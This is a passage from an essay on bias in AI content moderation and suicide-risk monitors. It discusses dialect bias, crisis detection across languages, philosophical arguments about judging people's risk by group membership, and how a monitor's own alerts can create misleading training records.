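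The problem has persisted since the early classifiers. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, a freely available toxicity model, and found that it scored African American English as nearly twice as toxic on average as standard American English. If a service removes posts using the same threshold for everyone, it removes a larger share of harmless posts by speakers of the dialect. Newer models may also perform poorly, and *Data Caricatures* (2025) suggests that one reason is a lack of training data. African American Language made up less than 0.2% of documents in 12 collections of text used to train language models.

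Reclaimed words are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five models on examples built from 109 templates of harmless uses of LGBTQ+ slurs and judged by gender-queer annotators. The models' F1 scores were lowest, at 0.24 or less, when the text showed that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, which a human reader would normally take as a sign that the word was harmless.

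*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon, with about five million queries. The services often treated words such as "black" as signs of hate. They wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and replies opposing hate, yet missed hateful messages that used coded language. People in the targeted groups therefore had more of their own speech wrongly flagged and were less protected from hate speech.

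People who describe racism they have suffered face a similar problem. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online by humans and machines* (Lee, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) examined real posts on a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms and human users all flagged first-person accounts of racism as toxic disproportionately often. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed felt a weaker sense of belonging in the community.

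None of these studies measured how well suicide risk is detected. OpenAI's moderation service scores text for self-harm as well as hate, but bias in one score doesn't prove bias in the other. Still, a false alarm for hate or abuse can lead people to miss signs of suicide risk. If a filter removes a teenager's post about racist bullying, friends who might have noticed the despair in it never see it. If a school's monitoring software labels the post as abuse, the school may send it to the person in charge of discipline instead of a counselor.

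### Crisis detection outside standard English

Most tests of crisis detection are still in standard English, including the one by Rein and colleagues, which used 718 conversations. No published test seems to compare how well chatbots detect a crisis in different dialects of English. The Nigerian Pidgin screener comes closest, but its developers didn't compare its results with the same models' results on standard English. Bark, a school monitoring product, analyzed English and Spanish when researchers studied its data, so pupils' messages in Somali or Vietnamese may not have been monitored.

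*EMPATH* (2026) is a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots that covers Mexican Spanish, in which idioms and indirect expressions of distress differ from those in English. An automated auditor talks to the chatbot over several turns, and a separate model judges the replies. The benchmark tests the product as people use it, with its added safeguards, which matters because apps can be safer than their underlying models. The judge model may miss an indirect plea for help too, so the benchmark also has to check the judge.

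*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested several models on what people said in calls to a helpline in Levantine Arabic. One multilingual model reached a sensitivity of 100% by marking every call as at risk. Since 52% of the calls in that test were at risk, it was right 52% of the time.

Translating the calls into English could preserve the models' performance, which would let a helpline use existing English systems. The researchers say this needs checking on other data. The result also may not hold for chatbots or school accounts, because people who call a crisis line have already decided to ask for help, and many probably state their problem directly. Translation is more likely to lose the meaning of a message that only hints at a problem, as with the Chinese word *nanshou*.

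## The moral arguments for and against judging risk by group

A designer who knew a monitor's exact error rates for every group would still have to decide whether it is acceptable to judge people's risk by their group. The main argument in favour is that a monitor without group information judges everyone by how the majority speaks. Opponents reply that judging by group fails to treat people as individuals, that an accurate belief about a group can still wrong a person, and that generalizations tend to produce the records that seem to confirm them.

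### Why ignoring groups is not neutral

The argument for encoding group differences has four premises:

1. A monitor without group information learns the majority's way of expressing distress.
2. It therefore misses more at-risk people in groups that express distress differently.
3. Missing equally ill people because of how they speak is unfair.
4. Encoding how those groups express distress would reduce the number missed.

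The claim about what a monitor learns is only partly right. In the audit of Twitter classifiers, adding White users to the training data also improved the results for other groups, so some signs of depression are shared across groups. A monitor that raises fewer alerts for a group also isn't necessarily missing people, because the group may have fewer people at risk.

The claim about fairness seems to conflict with the ideal of treating everyone alike. Some philosophers think this conflict puts doctors in a dilemma, and Andy Egan has argued that people should be willing to make inaccurate judgments to treat others fairly. In *Stereotyping Patients* (2019), the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot rejects this answer for medicine. She argues that a doctor who risks a wrong diagnosis for the sake of equal treatment is negligent, because fair care includes a reasonable effort to get the diagnosis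 right. She gives the example of a city where many people in poor housing have lead poisoning. The symptoms, such as headaches and trouble concentrating, fit many conditions, so a doctor who doesn't know that a patient is poor may never think of lead.

Encoding a group's differences is much less certain to help its members. A separate model did no better for Black Facebook users, and several clinical models that used group attributes failed the conditions for fair use.

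Puddifoot also argues that an accurate association can make a doctor's judgment worse. In an experiment she cites, researchers showed doctors faces too briefly for the doctors to notice them. After a Black face, the doctors responded faster to the names of diseases they associated with Black patients. Some of these associations were wrong, such as the one with drug abuse. Others were accurate, such as the one with high blood pressure, which affects about 41% of Black Americans and 27% of White Americans. But a busy doctor who thinks of high blood pressure first may not ask the questions that would reveal a different illness. The association can also bring others to mind, such as a stereotype that Black patients are uncooperative, which makes the doctor less likely to believe what the patient reports.

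Doctors may also count the same fact twice, which Puddifoot calls "double book-keeping". Suppose a patient has either condition X or condition Y, and X is twice as common as Y in the patient's group. If a symptom fits both equally well, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of X. A doctor who also lets the group influence how she reads the symptom might treat it as favouring X by 2 to 1. She would then put the odds at 4 to 1, or 80%, without having learned anything new. A symptom can mean different things in different groups, but the doctor needs evidence for that beyond knowing which condition is more common.

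A statistical model that fits the weights for group and symptom together largely avoids double counting. A language model told that users from one country express depression through physical symptoms may still double count, because nothing limits how many times it applies that instruction to the same message.

Puddifoot wants doctors to reduce the bias that information about a patient's group triggers. She doesn't recommend hiding that information from them, since doing so would hurt many of the patients it was meant to protect. In her later book, *How Stereotypes Deceive Us*, she goes further and argues that an inaccurate but egalitarian attitude can sometimes lead to more accurate judgments than a stereotype that reflects reality.

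On this argument, operators therefore have a duty to find out whom their monitors miss. Using a group attribute is one possible remedy, but it helps only if it reduces errors for that group. Teaching the monitor to recognize the group's idioms of distress may help more, and doesn't require guessing who belongs to the group.

### Treating people as individuals

A common objection to judging risk by group is that a monitor violates people's right to be treated as individuals when it uses group membership. Whether it does so depends on what treating someone as an individual requires.

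Treating people as individuals can't mean never judging them by group membership. In *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018), the philosopher Erin Beeghly imagines a five-year-old who loses her mother in a grocery store. The girl sees a stranger in a uniform, assumes he works there and expects him to help. She has judged him entirely by his apparent group, but it is hard to believe she has wronged him.

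Beeghly discusses two definitions that avoid this result. On Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's, you treat someone as an individual if your treatment takes into account all the relevant information you can reasonably get, including statistics. Benjamin Eidelson's definition has two conditions:

- Character condition: you give reasonable weight to evidence of how the person has shaped their own life, if that evidence is relevant and reasonably available.
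- Agency condition: if you make judgments about the person's choices, you don't disparage their capacity to choose for themselves.

Suppose two patients tell a doctor that they sleep badly. The doctor asks one patient five questions about pain because that patient is Chinese, but asks the other, a Canadian, only one.

On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, the doctor may take nationality into account if it is relevant. The studies in Hunan and Malaysia give mixed evidence on whether nationality is relevant to pain. The extra questions are harmless if they add to what the doctor knows, but in a short appointment they might leave no time to ask about suicidal thoughts. The doctor may also be failing her Canadian patient, since Western patients often have bodily complaints too.

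Eidelson's character condition applies less to pain, because nobody chooses to have a headache. But people do choose how to describe their troubles. If the Chinese patient says that her marriage is ending and the doctor keeps asking about her back, the doctor is ignoring the best evidence available. The agency condition matters for suicide because a risk score partly predicts what a person will do. On Beeghly's reading, a statistical prediction can satisfy this condition because it leaves open what the person will choose. A reviewer who concluded that people from this patient's culture are incapable of asking for help would violate the condition.

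In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals can require attention to race. A graduate school might treat having a faculty mentor as a sign of a student's initiative. But in a field experiment he cites, faculty were more likely to respond to white men who sought a mentor. A committee that ignores race and gender will then overrate the initiative of white men and underrate everyone else's. A monitor that treats frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression may make a similar mistake, since use of the word rose with depression only among white Facebook users.

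Eidelson accepts that there can be other reasons not to use race. For example, openly correcting for race might make people more conscious of it in a setting where that does more harm than good.

Both definitions have gaps. Beeghly imagines a bigot who sees gay protesters from a bus and silently thinks of them as degenerates. He can't get off to learn more about them, so that information isn't reasonably available and he satisfies both definitions. Yet he clearly wrongs them. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition also applies to a cup in a cupboard, so it can't explain why people, unlike cups, deserve to be treated as individuals. Beeghly concludes that the objection always depends on a deeper one, such as disrespect, and covers only some wrongful stereotyping.

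The definitions have the same gaps when applied to monitors. A system that knew only a user's nationality could satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's definition by judging on nationality alone. That judgment would be harder to justify from a chatbot that could have asked how the user felt. The definition also seems to favour reading more of people's private messages, since that would supply more relevant information. Neither definition was meant to settle whether an operator may read them, which is a question about privacy.

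The argument that people should be judged as individuals is therefore a strong reason not to let a generalization about a group outweigh what a person has said, but it doesn't rule out using group information.

### Accurate beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers argue that judging people by group can be wrong even when the judgment uses all the available evidence. The argument runs as follows:

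1. We can wrong people by what we believe about them, as well as by how we treat them.
2. A belief based on an accurate group statistic can wrong someone in this way.
3. When a belief risks wronging someone, we need more evidence before we are justified in holding it.

The philosopher Rima Basu, in *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019), gives the example of a social club with 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. Staff and guests wear the same formal clothes. A member named Agnes sees a Black man standing to one side and believes that he works there. The chance that she is right is

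50 / (50 + 5) ≈ 91%

Most people would accept a forecast of rain on evidence that good, yet Agnes seems to have wronged the man. Basu explains this with a threshold. A person is justified in believing a claim p on evidence E only if

P(p | E) ≥ t

Moral encroachment is the view that the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief can rise with what is morally at stake. A similar idea about practical stakes is easier to accept. A waiter's being "pretty sure" that a dish contains no nuts is enough for a diner who dislikes them, but not for one with a deadly allergy.

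Basu calls her version "radical" because the stakes go beyond the risk of being mistaken. The club has so few Black members because it excluded them. As she puts it, "Facts may not be racist, but they may be products of racism." On Basu's view, Agnes should take this history into account and demand more evidence, and she wrongs the man even if he does work there.

Each premise has its critics. Some object that only actions can wrong people. Basu replies that a man's belief that women are bad drivers is insulting even if he promises never to act on it. Christine Bratu, in *How (Not) To Wrong Others with Our Thoughts*, makes a liberal moral case against the idea that beliefs alone can wrong others. Mark Schroeder accepts that beliefs can wrong people but, according to Basu, thinks that only false ones do.

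The most direct reply is that belief should depend on evidence alone. Georgi Gardiner defends this view in a podcast episode about her work, Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020). She argues that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence doesn't support them or because the believer has made an error in statistical reasoning, so there is no need to raise the threshold of evidence on moral grounds. Basu (2018), in *The wrongs of racist beliefs*, thinks this kind of account can't deal with the "supposedly rational racist", whose beliefs fit the evidence found in an unjust world.

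They disagree about whether such a person could exist. Someone who sides with Gardiner could say that Agnes is justified in believing only that the man is probably on the staff, not that he is. But by that reasoning, she also seems unjustified in believing that it will rain, unless the two cases differ in some other way. Basu's example shows that something is wrong with Agnes's judgment, but not that a higher standard of evidence is the right explanation.

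A monitor has no beliefs, so the argument applies mainly to the people who read its alerts. If they demanded more evidence before believing that a Black or immigrant user was at risk, they would miss more of the users they meant to respect. Basu herself raises a similar worry that extra caution in forming beliefs can do harm, since refusing to believe a woman who reports a sexual assault can wrong her. An operator can avoid much of the dispute by weighing the moral harms when setting the alert threshold. Even someone who thinks that evidence alone should govern belief can accept this.

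In *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2020), Basu separates the claim that morality affects whether a belief is justified from the claim that beliefs can wrong people because of their role in relationships. A user could therefore feel wronged by a reviewer who saw her as "another immigrant case", even if the standard of evidence never changed.

In *Beyond accuracy*, the philosopher Jessie Munton (2019) looks for a flaw in the reasoning itself. She distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is whether people can safely extend it to new cases. *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, an interview write-up from Hear This Idea, illustrates this with Dalmatians. A high proportion of them are infertile because their owners have them spayed. If you relied on the statistic alone, you might tell a friend not to bother having her Dalmatian spayed, even though it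 could still have puppies.

This is probably the most useful of these objections for designers, because they can test for the flaw. Kleinman's figures from 1980 could be accurate about his patients and still be weak evidence of how a Chinese student writes to a chatbot now. To apply them to the student, a designer would need to know why the patients mentioned headaches first and whether that reason still holds.

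Lawrence Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, adds a concern about how people hold generalizations. He defines a stereotype as a false or misleading generalization that its holder largely protects from contrary evidence. Someone who was taught that Midwesterners are unfriendly but drops the idea after meeting friendly ones had a false belief but not a stereotype. An accurate claim about how a group expresses distress isn't a stereotype by this definition either. Beeghly and Puddifoot use the word more broadly, to include accurate generalizations.

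However, a generalization can become as rigid as a stereotype once someone writes it into a monitor's prompt. It stays the same no matter how many users don't fit it, unless someone reviews the results and rewrites it. Blum also warns against treating a comparison between groups as a fact about most members of one group.

Munton (2023) argues in *Lost in (Modal) Space* that there can be good reasons to neglect a group's current statistics, because someone who always fits their beliefs to how things are may find it harder to learn how they could be different. An operator who investigates only the people an existing rule flags has a similar problem, since they may not learn about the cases the rule misses.

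### How a rule creates its own evidence

A monitor's alerts lead to interviews, and developers may train the next version on the records of those interviews. If the old version detected only one sign of distress, most of the recorded cases will show that sign, and the new version will learn to detect it too.

In a hypothetical example, a school district has 1,000 students from one community. The designer of its AI monitor has read that people in this community express distress through physical symptoms, so the monitor flags these students only if they mention pain. A counselor interviews every flagged student and correctly records who is at risk. The district records the unflagged students as not at risk without interviewing them.

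| What the student mentions | Students | Truly at risk | Recorded as at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 220 | 40 (18%) | 40 (18%) |
| Hopelessness | 150 | 60 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Neither | 630 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 40 |

Hopelessness is really the better sign, but a model trained on these records would learn that it is harmless in this community. It would flag the same kind of students as the old model and produce the same kind of records. An audit that used those records would find a sensitivity of 100%, so the generalization would appear to be true of all at-risk students when it is true of only 40% of them.

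Finding some of the students whom the monitor missed doesn't solve the problem. If parents and teachers identify 10 of the 60, the recorded risk for hopelessness rises to 10 in 150, or about 7%, which is still well below the 18% for pain.

The counselor could also make the loop worse. Puddifoot cites research showing that people notice evidence that fits a stereotype and interpret ambiguous evidence to match it. If the counselor shares the designer's assumption and wrongly records 20 students with pain as at risk, the recorded rate of risk among students with pain rises to 60 in 220, or 27%.

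A model trained on deaths is less exposed to this loop, because officials record a death whether or not there was an alert. But officials may misclassify deaths, and successful help can make a dangerous sign look safe. If everyone who mentioned hopelessness received good care and survived, hopelessness would no longer seem to predict suicide. A monitor built on a fixed prompt doesn't learn from the records, but its operator may still cite them as proof that the prompt works.

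To break the loop, the district has to learn about students the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the counselor also interviews a random tenth of the 780 unflagged students. On average, these 78 students would include 15 who had mentioned hopelessness, of whom 6, or 40%, would be at risk (95% confidence interval roughly 20% to 64%). Even this small sample would suggest that the monitor misses an important sign. When retraining the model, the developer would count each of the 78 students ten times, since each represents ten unflagged students, and would treat the risk of students nobody had interviewed as unknown.

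Random interviews would add about a third to the counselor's work, and asking students about suicide unprompted would require consent and a plan for those who report suicidal thoughts. An anonymous survey would take less work, but nobody could follow up with a student in danger. It also helps if the counselor interviews students before learning which rule flagged them.

### Who may interpret another person's suffering

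A monitor's score and a counselor's record are both interpretations of what someone else is going through. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways such interpretations can be unjust. In testimonial injustice, a listener believes someone less because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an experience. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which women struggled to explain, even to themselves, before it had a name.

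The two injustices seem to call for different changes to a monitor. If a Punjabi woman complains of a "sinking heart", a reviewer who has never heard the idiom will probably misunderstand her. Adding the idiom to the monitor would help, because the reviewer lacks a concept that her community already has. A reviewer who knows that she is Punjabi and therefore treats all her chest pains as sadness may commit testimonial injustice, because he no longer takes her word about her own body.

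Puddifoot describes another harm, which the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls testimonial smothering. People who expect a listener to ignore or misread them hold back what they would otherwise say. An immigrant who finds that a chatbot attributes every problem to her immigration status may stop mentioning her status, even when it is relevant.

In her essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position changes the effect of their words. A privileged person who speaks for an oppressed group can, even with good intentions, strengthen the group's oppression. But she thinks outsiders should sometimes speak, because staying silent can mean abandoning people whom nobody else will hear. She asks speakers to examine their motives, be accountable for what they say and look at its effects.

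Her questions apply well to designers who write down how a community expresses distress. The researchers who rewrote the suicide questionnaire with autistic adults followed much of her advice by interviewing the people they were writing for and reporting the generalization that failed. A designer who copies a sentence about "Asian patients" from a textbook follows none of that advice.

Community members can still disagree or be wrong about someone else. The autistic adults who read chatbots' cautious advice were divided over it, and veterans may underestimate distress that their culture teaches them to endure. A panel of insiders can explain what a phrase usually means, but only the person who wrote it knows what they meant by it in a particular message.

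Even that person's authority has limits. Someone who says "I'm fine" may be hiding a plan to die, and a counselor can reasonably doubt that statement if other messages suggest danger. Taking people seriously as witnesses to their own suffering doesn't require believing every reassurance, but it does require basing any doubt on what they have said or done, not on their nationality.

### Whether offering help changes the argument

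Many familiar objections to judging by group come from policing and employment, where the judgment leads to a search or a rejection. A risk monitor is supposed to lead to help, so a mistaken judgment might be much easier to excuse.

In support of this, Blum notes that Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. A teacher would be wrong to treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out. But the same statistic might justify watching more closely for signs that the student is having trouble, and stepping in earlier. In the second case, the teacher uses the generalization to decide when to look, then responds to what she finds.

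Offering help weakens the objection from individuality the most, provided that the help begins with a question and the person can decline it. The doctor who asks about pain does little harm if she listens to the answer. Offering help weakens Basu's argument less, because she holds that the belief itself wrongs the person. Several language models have expressed that kind of belief in sympathetic replies, attributing users' distress to an identity they had only mentioned. The feedback loop doesn't depend on the operator's motives. In the school example, everyone wanted to help, and the monitor still missed 60 of the 100 students at risk.

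Operators also use the word "help" for everything from a helpline banner to an involuntary psychiatric evaluation or a call to hostile parents. The last two need nearly as strong a justification as a punishment, whatever the operator intends.

Help can also be scarce. When a list has a fixed length, as REACH VET's does, a generalization that lowers someone's score can mean they miss a phone call that might have saved their life, and they will never know they missed it. One response is to let generalizations prompt extra questions but never lower anyone's score. This works for a chatbot that can easily ask everyone another question, but not for a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, where extra attention for one patient means less for another.
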